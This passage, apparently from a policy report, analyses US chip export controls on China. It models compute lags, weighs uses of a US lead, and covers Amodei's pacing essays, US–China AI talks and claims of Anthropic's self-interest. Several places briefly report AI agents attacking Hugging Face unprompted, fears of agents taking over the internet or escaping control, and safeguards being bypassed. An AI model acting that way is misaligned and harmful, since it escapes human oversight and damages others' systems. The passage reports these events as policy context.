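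Suppose, as before, that both countries have equally good models when AI takes over research, that neither copies the other, and that compute grows 2.5-fold a year in both. If the US has k times China's compute, China matches the first year of American progress after T years, where

2.5^T = 1 + 1.5k

With k = 12, T is about 3.2 years, so China is 27 months behind. The table uses Rhodium's ratios for 2027 and 2030. In each pair, the first figure is for weak Chinese chip production and the second is for strong production.

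| Automation | Controls | Compute ratio | Lag | What the compounding argument predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | Tight | 12 | 27 months | The US pulls ahead before Chinese factories can replace foreign chips. Most of the controls' costs come later. |
| Before 2028 | Loose | 7 | 20 months | The US still pulls ahead, but by less, and Chinese laboratories run more automated researchers on American chips. |
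| After 2030 | Tight | 17 or 5 | 31 or 16 months | The US gains its largest lead if Chinese chipmaking has stayed weak, and a much smaller one if it has grown. |
| After 2030 | Loose | 5 or 3 | 16 or 10 months | The lead is smaller, but the US can cut off much of China's compute because Chinese companies rent it. |

Tight controls add seven months to China's lag if automation comes early. If it comes after 2030, they add 15 months if Chinese chip production is weak and six if it is strong, but nothing if the controls caused production to go from weak to strong. Late automation therefore doesn't automatically favour loosening controls. The case for controls weakens if automation arrives after China has enough chips of its own, which may not happen by 2030. Astral Codex Ten expects China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s, and ICLE's unfavourable scenario is also at least a decade away.

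Copying would shorten all these lags, and early automation could make theft easier. Lifland and colleagues think that if a developer trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. Later automation would give American laboratories more time to improve their security.

Since nobody knows the date, the choice also depends on which mistake would be worse. Let P be the chance that automation comes early, B the benefit of tight controls if it does, and C their net cost if it doesn't. Tight controls are the better bet when

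P × B > (1 − P) × C

A 20 percent chance of early automation is enough if B is four times C, but the chance has to exceed 67 percent if B is only half of C. Someone who believes an early lead would last for decades will set B very high and support the controls even while doubting the forecasts for 2027, while someone who expects China to catch up within a year by copying can believe the forecasts and still oppose the controls.

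### If automation is gradual

The four cases assume that AI takes over research at a particular time. Rhodium treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, because leading laboratories have used AI for years to write code and make better use of their chips. Anthropic still employs people, but it said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

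Cotra estimates how far Anthropic has already come in automating AI research. A model's ability depends on both training compute and methods, so if better methods alone have doubled the speed of overall progress, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. Her estimate is very uncertain and relies on the same Cobb-Douglas formula that economists dispute.

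With that formula, the same compute gap gives the leader a larger advantage in research as AI does more of the labour. The benefit of the controls would therefore grow each year, starting before full automation. This weakens Brookings' argument, because the US would lose something by loosening the controls even if superintelligence were years away. It also makes it less plausible that the window for tightening the controls is only a few months, since tightening them a year late would still help.

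Gradual automation would give officials time to adjust, which is why ICLE recommends flexible controls. But officials would need to know how fast research was speeding up, and AI companies hold the best evidence of that.

American policy could also delay automation. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause or substantial pacing. Rhodium reports the hawks' view that the US can safely pace its own development only if China slows down too. But pacing would give Chinese chipmakers more time, so the controls would have to stay effective longer.

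### Chips already installed

Export controls restrict new supplies of chips but don't stop companies from using those already in their data centres. Astral Codex Ten attributes the best-known Chinese models mainly to American chips that companies stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in afterwards. The rules that BIS issued in 2022 and 2023 could therefore have only a limited effect on the Chinese models of 2025.

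Old chips matter less when the total supply grows quickly. In the earlier example, where China has to rely on its own factories, the compute ratio rises from 7 to about 9.5 after six months and 12 after a year. If the controls were fully effective from January 2027 and a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived that July, only about half of the first year's increase would have happened by then.

Some controls take effect faster than others. Chinese companies rent about a third of their compute abroad, and they lose it as soon as a supplier ends the contract. Controls on chipmaking machines work much more slowly. Limits on rental and chip sales therefore matter most if AI research is automated before 2028, and controls on machines matter more if it is automated after 2030. Ben Thompson's preference for strict controls on equipment and none on finished chips makes sense for someone who expects a long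 contest.

Growth in American compute also limits how long a sale of chips does harm. If the US sold China chips equal to 10 percent of American compute in 2027, and American compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, those chips would equal only 0.6 percent of American compute in 2030. A single large sale would therefore do most of its damage within a year or two, although annual sales would keep replacing the old chips. If American compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, for instance because electricity was short, the chips sold in 2027 would still equal 3 percent of it in 2030.

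## What a durable US lead is supposed to achieve

On the simple model in the previous section, tight controls add about seven months to China's lag if AI takes over research before 2028. Premise 5 is that a lead like this is worth having, but its value depends on what the US does with it. Proponents want to use it to bargain with Beijing from a stronger position, build a coalition of democracies, keep the most powerful AI out of China's hands altogether, and gain time to make AI safe. These aims compete. If American developers spend six months of their lead on safety work, they can't also use those months to pull further ahead.

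### Four uses for a lead

Bargaining means using the lead to get terms from China on safety, arms or trade. Anthropic argues that engagement on AI safety is most likely to succeed when the US has a large advantage, and expects the same advantage to give Washington leverage on trade. If China is only a few months behind, it can hope to overtake the US and has little reason to accept limits. It would gain more from rules that also bind the US if it were two years behind. But the lead has to outlast the negotiations. The first US–Soviet talks on limiting strategic nuclear weapons took two and a half years, longer than the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for.

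The second aim is what Amodei calls an entente in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI, if only for a time, partly by denying its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As the coalition grew, its adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing. The plan is attractive because China could eventually join. It requires American AI to stay clearly better than anything China offers for the years other governments take to choose a side.

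Those governments also have to trust the US to keep supplying them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined security concerns. A Chinese open-weight model may be some months behind, but nobody can withdraw it once a ministry has downloaded it.

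The most ambitious aim is a unipolar world, in which China does not catch up in time to matter. Amodei's best argument for it is that parity in AI would favour China because China has the larger industrial base, while a US lead in AI would make up for American weakness in manufacturing. This requires a lead large enough to decide a war, and the US has to turn that lead into weapons before China catches up.

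Slack is time in which the leader can slow down without falling behind. Suppose American developers are L months ahead and slow to a fraction s of their normal pace, while Chinese developers carry on as before. The lead then shrinks by 1 − s months every month and runs out after

L / (1 − s) months

A nine-month lead lasts 18 months if the US slows development to half speed, or nine months if it stops completely. In both cases, the US has delayed its own progress by nine months when China catches up. The US can choose how quickly to use up its lead, but the size of the lead determines the total delay.

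A given lead allows a longer delay if Chinese progress depends on American progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, since the American models available to Chinese companies would be less capable. If China lost half a month of progress for every month the US gave up, a nine-month lead would allow 18 months of delay.

| Aim | How large the lead must be | How long it must last |
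|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | large enough that China doubts it can soon catch up | through the negotiations and the first years of an agreement |
| Entente | large enough that other countries prefer American AI to a cheaper Chinese alternative | several years |
| Unipolarity | large enough to decide a war | until the US has a military advantage that China cannot undo |
| Slack | as long as the delay that safety work needs | until the leader has used it up |

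A modest lead can serve only some of these aims. A ten-month lead provides useful slack but is probably too short for an entente. Slack and bargaining don't require the US to stay ahead forever, so the lead doesn't have to compound for either. Unipolarity requires something like a compounding lead, or a military advantage that lasts after China catches up in AI.

### The pacing essays

In September 2026 Amodei made slack central to his case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build the next generation of AI, and because in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face,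 a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He worried that a more capable group of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

In January 2025, Amodei hoped this feedback might make an American lead last. By September 2026, he thought developers should pursue the feedback very carefully, if at all.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, independent evaluators would work inside each leading developer with roughly the same access as an employee, and Anthropic committed itself to this at once. In the second, developers in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

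Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei as saying that the AI slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. He argued that if the US slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore also asked Washington to enlarge the lead. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked it not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. He also wanted measures against unauthorised distillation and better security at AI companies. He believed that these steps, done well, would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

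Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anthropic hoped in May for a lead of the same length, so his plan could use up the whole lead. The measured lag is shorter, at three to ten months.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, turns the plan into principles for legislation. These would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. They would also limit the pace of AI development and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and described his China policy as coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei backed the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.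 He also argued that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

The speed limit would take the form of a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed one large training run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these measures would gain:

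| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

He estimates that the six-week delay to a training run would set the US back only two or three days. All the figures are medians and very uncertain. Those for the longer wait assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, the longer wait would set the US back no more than five months, which is above the lowest estimate of the lag but within the measured range. The US could probably adopt Amodei's speed limit without losing its lead.

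Other safety measures would delay the US even less. Astral Codex Ten estimates that current safety demands would affect the race with China by perhaps 1 to 2 percent. If that means the US would progress as though it had 2 percent less compute, and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the delay would be about eight days.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any plausible American lead would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. He sees a lead mainly as a fallback. Seven extra months from the controls could make a real difference to safety if Amodei is right that a year or two is enough. But if Lifland is right, the US needs an agreement with China, and the controls are worth having only if they don't prevent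 one.

### Whether the demands fit together

Amodei asks for limits at home, tight controls on China and coordination with Beijing. The first two are compatible because the controls give the US time to slow down. But the lead can widen as he predicts only if the controls slow China more than the limits slow the US. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement also weakens the feedback that was supposed to make the lead compound. During each waiting period, Chinese laboratories could still use their newest models for research, though with fewer chips.

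Limits at home also help with coordination, because a country that has already slowed down is more convincing when it asks others to follow. Lifland would pause partly to show Beijing that the US is serious.

The trouble is between the controls and coordination. Suppose Washington offers an agreement that would slow both countries and freeze the American lead. Let S be what the added safety is worth to Chinese leaders, p the chance that they would catch up by refusing and racing on, and G how much better off they would be as equals than as permanent inferiors. They gain from accepting if

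S > p × G

Tight controls reduce p, China's chance of catching up. If S is 15 and G is 80, China refuses an agreement when it has an even chance, because p × G is 40, which is more than S. It accepts when the controls cut that chance to 10 percent, because p × G falls to 8. This is Anthropic's case for negotiating from strength. But if the controls, and the way Americans talk about them, convince Chinese leaders that the US would use its superiority to weaken or overthrow them, G also rises. If G rises to 200, p × G is 20, and China refuses even with a 10 percent chance. These numbers are invented to illustrate how enlarging the lead can make an agreement more or less likely.

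Washington has some control over G. It could offer China medicines, model access or chips under an agreement, as in the entente, to make second place more bearable. It could also change its tone. Mowshowitz supports export controls but writes in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that an aggressively adversarial framing is unlikely to produce good outcomes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter from a freelance policy adviser, calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has labelled it a "grave danger". It cites a study which found that describing an adversary negatively makes the public more resistant to cooperating with it, even against a common threat. The writer admits that the study concerned the public, not the leaders who would negotiate.

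S depends on how seriously Chinese leaders take the risks of AI. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures show weak safeguards against misuse, but they are weak evidence of whether Beijing fears losing control of AI. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent AI security risks. Shultz accuses Amodei of implying, without evidence, that people in China don't care about such risks, and disputes his claim that American companies are carefully preventing them.

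### Beijing's response and the talks of 2026

The Chinese foreign ministry responded to the September essay within two days. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. An editorial in the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

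The news report *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes the technology policy observer Xiang Ligang, who found it contradictory to seek China's cooperation on pacing AI development while restricting its chips, computing power and models. In comments to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if the US wants China's help on safety while restricting its compute.

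Amodei's essays don't fully answer her. Shultz reports that in a CBS interview Amodei would grant only that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. Both governments would want such a treaty whoever was ahead, so getting one would take little bargaining power. A limit on the pace of AI research would be much harder to agree on, because it directly affects who is ahead.

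Ten days after Guo's remarks, Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington during a state visit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Chip controls are not on the list, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) concludes that the visit left the technology competition unresolved.

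The governments even described the dialogue differently. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while Xinhua's list used "AI". According to the American account, the two presidents had agreed to use the White House's term (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

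Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

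The chip controls were in force throughout the talks, and BIS extended them to remote access in November, so they evidently don't prevent all coordination. But neither side made a major concession. An incident channel is useful to both countries whoever is ahead, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow was after 1963. Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay, but it falls far short of the global pacing he proposes. The talks are therefore weak evidence about whether China would accept a limit on AI research.

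### A rival that acts first

If Chinese leaders expect permanent inferiority, they may try to sabotage US AI projects as well as refuse an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state will try to stop a rival that approaches dominance in AI. It could spy on the rival's projects, sabotage training runs with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it could keep the peace by deterring any country from trying for dominance.

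*The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy*, that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development if it believed US companies were close to AGI. An overwhelming lead that Americans see as a safety cushion could look like a "closing window" to China. The chip controls somewhat increase the danger to Taiwan by reducing China's stake in TSMC's factories.

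This objection is strongest against the goal of unipolarity, since a country that wants only slack, meaning extra time for safety work, doesn't need to keep its rival permanently behind. But Chinese leaders cannot easily tell which goal the US is pursuing. The same chips and data centres serve both, and a US government that first wanted time for safety could later decide to use its lead to seek dominance.

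Sabotage would also be a gamble. Developers keep copies of their models in several places, and American compute is spread over many sites, so a covert attack might gain China only weeks. Destroying enough data centres to gain years would mean openly attacking a nuclear power. China would also have to act at the right time, which would be hard to judge. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how fast research was accelerating.

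Beijing has not acted as if the next two years will be decisive. It let Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong while Chinese companies were desperate for them, and put its own chip industry first. This suggests that Chinese leaders don't currently believe the compounding-lead argument. But they could come to believe it, and American officials and executives make that more likely when they say a lead will be decisive, as Trump did in September when he said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

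Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept chip controls. They would track advanced chips closely to keep them from terrorists and rogue states, and they want the US to make more chips at home so that it depends less on Taiwan. They object to an open bid for dominance, such as a government crash programme to build superintelligence. A proponent of the compounding-lead argument could accept that objection and settle for a lead that is useful but not overwhelming, though nobody has shown how to stop a compounding lead from growing beyond that point.

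### Whether the US could promise restraint

The US could try to reassure China by promising not to exploit its lead, but once the lead is decisive, nothing outside the US forces it to keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can prevent an agreement even when both sides would be better off with one. If Chinese leaders believe the US will keep its promise with probability q, the added safety is worth q × S to them. With the earlier figures of 15 for S and 8 for p × G, they accept only if q is above 53 percent.

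Chinese officials have reasons to doubt that the US would keep an agreement. The US reversed its policy on the H20 within three months, and the next president can undo whatever this one agrees to. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Chinese officials who read that may doubt that Anthropic, which is asking for a slowdown, would keep its own best models out of such operations.

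Congress could help by passing a limit on the pace of AI development, which would be harder to drop than a company's pledge. Embedded evaluators would report breaches, but they answer to American institutions that China has little reason to trust. Verification that doesn't depend on trust is a better remedy. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* compares it to the technical tools that made nuclear arms control possible, and argues that it would let both countries slow down without taking each other's word. The Institute for Progress recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities.

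The chip controls make a limit on AI research harder to verify. Verification would probably require each country to declare its chips, but outsiders can only guess how many smuggled chips China has, and the owners have good reason to hide them. China could hardly give an accurate count without exposing the networks that still supply it. An agreement might have to include an amnesty so that laboratories could declare smuggled chips without losing them.

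### Whether a lead in AI gives the US power

All four aims depend on the US being able to control its own AI systems. Amodei himself thinks agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage if they were more capable. Bauschard points out that Amodei fears systems that escape human control but treats the same systems as obedient tools of national governments when he discusses China. If American AI is unreliable, a one-year lead means the US faces the dangers that much sooner.

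The objection that developers may be unable to control their systems counts heavily against using a lead to race ahead, but it supports using the lead as slack, or time to fix those systems. The leader may not use the time that way. Competing American laboratories may use up the lead racing each other, each releasing models early to avoid losing customers. Amodei's domestic limits are meant to prevent this. Without them, the export controls could give the US extra time that no laboratory uses to fix its systems.

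Even a fully controlled model may not give a country much power. Bauschard asks what the US is supposed to lead in, since one country can have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and trained engineers. Drones also need minerals, components, energy and military units that know how to use them. Anthropic partly agrees. It counts domestic adoption, worldwide distribution and political stability as fronts of the competition alongside model quality, and accepts that China could make up for a weaker model by adopting AI faster.

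The military advantage from a lead in AI depends on the kind of capability. Anthropic expects governments to field new software abilities, such as targeting or cyberattack, within weeks, but hardware takes years. If the US had an 18-month lead in AI but needed three years to turn a new model into weapons, while China needed only 18 months, both countries would field those weapons at the same time. The lead would give the US an advantage in cyber operations but none in drones. Amodei's unipolar world thus depends on American industry speeding up too, perhaps with the help of AI.

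If AI confers great power, concentrating that power is dangerous in a democracy too. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the few companies that lead the world in AI are all American. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself, and thinks people should take Amodei's warnings just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. Amodei's second essay partly addresses this concern by asking for legislation that would let the government block a dangerous model, under a defined procedure that guards against secretive or arbitrary decisions.

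Governments are a danger as well. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI may remove this limit. It may also do so for an American president who wanted to ignore the courts, since he would rely less on officials who could resign or leak to the press. A proponent can reply that elections, courts and rival companies make abuse much less likely in the US than in China. That is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a weaker reason to prefer American dominance to a rough balance, because no other country could resist a dominant American government that abused its AI.

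### Chips as bargaining material

To bargain with China, the US needs something that China wants and that the US can give up without too much harm to itself. Chips look suitable, and Washington has already traded them once, in 2025, when it relaxed its policy on the H20 chip and linked the licences to Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that some China hawks saw the reversal as an attempt to win concessions before trade talks, while security experts and former officials condemned it in a letter to the commerce secretary. The trade worked, but in return China lifted a restriction that it had imposed only that April.

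Beijing has since held back purchases of the H20 and H200, which shows how little it will concede for chips. China would also want a steady supply in return for any lasting concession, because a single shipment soon becomes a tiny share of total compute. But it couldn't be sure that the next US administration would keep selling.

Under the compounding-lead argument, chips are a particularly bad concession for the US to offer, because each sale gives up part of the lead that was supposed to provide leverage. It would make no sense to sell them in return for tariff cuts or soybean purchases. A verified limit on AI research could justify a sale, since China would then be unable to use the chips for the purpose that matters most.

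Rented compute would suit such a deal better than exported chips, because the US could cut off access if China broke the terms. While its ban lasted, the AI OVERWATCH Act would stop the president from giving up Blackwell-class chips in a trade deal for little in return, but it would also require him to go back to Congress before offering them in exchange for a Chinese slowdown.

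## The charge that AI developers argue from self-interest

Anthropic, which has made the compounding-lead argument more fully than any other company, would profit if Washington acted on it. Critics say the company backs the chip controls to hurt its competitors and exaggerates the dangers of AI to get the policies it wants. A wish to hurt competitors would not affect whether the argument's premises are true. Exaggeration would weaken the argument more, because some premises depend on information that only the developers have.

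### What a developer could gain

A Chinese laboratory with fewer chips builds weaker models and serves fewer customers, which helps its American competitors. Olson (2026) points out in *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic* that Amodei has to convince buyers that Claude is good enough to justify a much higher price. A wider American lead would make that easier, so the outcome Anthropic wants for national security would also help its sales.

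Open-weight models put particular pressure on prices. An American company can download a Chinese model, adapt it and run it on its own hardware without paying Anthropic. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that the coding start-up Cursor and the AI company Thinking Machines both built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Chip controls cannot withdraw models that are already public, but they would probably make later Chinese models weaker.

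American developers could also get some of the chips that Chinese companies now use, though this gain is probably small. Taking over the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad would add about 7 percent to an American total of perhaps 14 million, and the added chips would be split among several developers.

A developer might also gain influence over regulation. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher at the Shenzhen Institute whom Stan quotes, argues that once people believe AI will determine national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. Governments consult and protect such companies, which can then press for rules that suit them.

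### The accusations

David Sacks has made the charge most often. On 14 October 2025, while he was the White House adviser on AI, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company bends rules to its own advantage. Sacks was complaining about state AI laws, not chips, and said those laws were damaging start-ups. In July 2026 he said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" from open models.

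He extended the charge to chip controls on the *All-In* podcast on 13 November 2026. *Was Jensen Taken Out Over Open Source?* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had funded AI safety groups for years, was about to sell shares to the public, and was offering Congress "ultimate power". He thought the company's allies wanted the government to control all models and all chips. In one publicly known donation, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and chip controls. Anthropic says the group can't use the money to influence elections. Such a gift can make support for the controls look broader than it is if people don't know who is paying.

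Jensen Huang suggested in September 2026 that the laboratories' alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks doubled as a sales pitch, according to Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*. Customers can take a warning about a model's hacking ability as evidence of that ability.

Chinese officials mostly accuse the US government rather than AI developers. On 14 September 2026 the *Global Times* carried a statement from China's commerce ministry that called Amodei's essay on pacing "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The newspaper attributed his proposals to commercial interests, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whom it interviewed, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Beijing's objections could also be self-interested, since China's AI companies would gain if the controls ended.

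### Anthropic's replies and record

Amodei concedes part of the charge. In July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, critics accused him of wanting to ban open-weight models. He replied that he had "never advocated" a ban (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). He admitted that a ban "would protect U.S. AI companies from competition", but said that had never been his goal (Quartz, 2026). He asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and for action against distillation. Those measures would also protect American companies, though less directly than a ban.

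Anthropic's best evidence of good faith is the business it has turned down. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. An executive put the cost in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The Decoder reports that the executive also told the *Financial Times* that competitors would probably pick up some of the business. Claude and ChatGPT were already officially blocked inside China, so the new rule mainly affected subsidiaries abroad and customers who used Claude through cloud services. In October 2025 Anthropic said it was still the only leading developer to refuse such customers. By February 2026 it put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Blocks AI Access For Firms Linked To Chinese Communist Party*.

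All these figures come from Anthropic, which has not published a breakdown. Even if they are right, the refusal could be good business. It makes distillation harder for Chinese rivals, and it lends credibility to a campaign that might be worth far more than the lost revenue. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). A policy that raised this value by a tenth of a percent would be worth $1.75 billion to shareholders. So the lost revenue shows that Anthropic will give up money now for its China policy, but not that it expects to lose overall.

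Amodei called for denying chips to adversaries in October 2024, two years before the listing, so the listing cannot explain where Anthropic's position came from. The company asked the White House for tighter controls in March 2025, and in January 2026 Amodei wrote that the US "should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party. Quartz thought his essay might be sincere but was also timed like marketing. Anthropic's consistency only partly answers the charge, because it has sold closed models throughout and has always stood to gain from weaker rivals. Its reasons have also shifted, from winning a lasting lead to gaining time for safety, while its request has stayed the same. A critic could take this as a sign that Anthropic

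chose the policy before the reasons. But a policy can have more than one good reason, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave Amodei grounds to worry more about safety.

Now that Anthropic is a public company, its shareholders also have a stake in the controls. Olson reports that Anthropic's shares fell on news of Huang's return to Nvidia, while technology stocks generally rose. Investors may have expected looser controls and stronger open models. Olson also offers a simpler explanation, which is that investors were choosing between companies that build AI infrastructure and companies that sell AI software.

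Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra from Biden's National Security Council, and he has since testified to the Senate for the company. The hire looks like a way to buy influence, though a former Biden official was an odd choice if the aim was to win over the Trump administration. Chhabra had already worked on technology policy at the council, so his Anthropic salary probably didn't create his views. But because Anthropic pays him, Congress should not count him as an independent witness.

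If Anthropic is trying to capture its regulators, it has had little success with the Trump administration. The Pentagon blacklisted the company after a dispute over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Trump called its leaders "leftwing nut jobs". In June 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's own models, which forced the company to withdraw its new model Fable days after release. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had told the White House that users could bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic may still be seeking influence, and it may have more success with the next Congress.

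Amodei has called for limits on the pace of AI development, which would bind Anthropic as well. Rhodium Group lists such limits, along with the loss of revenue from China, among the sacrifices that supporters of tight controls are prepared to make. But a leading company loses less from a limit that covers everyone than from one it adopts alone, because rivals can't use the time to overtake it.

### OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and others

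OpenAI is the closest comparison to Anthropic because it also earns its money mainly from closed models and faces the same Chinese competitors. If profit alone produced the compounding-lead argument, you would expect OpenAI to make it too, but it has not done so publicly. In July 2026 OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions on open-weight models, but Anthropic did not. The letter was about models, so you can't infer a company's view of chip controls from whether it signed.

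A purely commercial explanation has to account for this difference. OpenAI might prefer to let Anthropic take the political risk, since the controls would help both companies whoever argued for them, or it might want to stay on good terms with Nvidia and the White House. But the simpler explanation is that Amodei believes the argument more strongly than OpenAI's leaders do.

Microsoft's position on export controls fits its business of selling cloud computing around the world. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reports that Microsoft opposed the Diffusion Framework in early 2025, saying the rule "goes beyond what's needed" for national security. Opposing caps on chip exports to countries where Microsoft might build data centres is different from wanting to sell to China. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) observes that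 no major technology company proposed giving China leading American chips when the White House asked for advice on its AI strategy in March 2025.

That changed within months. By September 2025, after the administration had approved H20 sales, business leaders were promoting the benefits of exporting American technology. Lisa Su, who heads the chip designer AMD, said the most advanced chips "should be export controlled" but did not want American companies to miss opportunities abroad. Phenomenal World attributes the shift to companies looking for profits outside the US. Or they may have wanted to sell to China all along, and said so once it was politically safe.

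### Nvidia's interests and Huang's resignation

Nvidia has a more direct stake than Anthropic, because it earns money from each chip it is allowed to sell in China. The US government also has a stake, because Trump set its share of licensed H200 sales at 25 percent. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the third quarter of 2026 were all H200s, the government would receive $600 million.

While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can probably find other buyers for much of what it doesn't send to China. Its larger, long-term interest is in keeping Chinese programmers on its software and Huawei small. Open-weight models also help Nvidia, because they let many more companies run AI on its chips. Huang's main arguments, that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance and that open models benefit the US, both favour his company. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers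 Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported that he was still defending licensed sales in December. Yet in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee, he said the US should always get the best chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He and Amodei therefore agree that the US should have more compute than China, but disagree about how much more.

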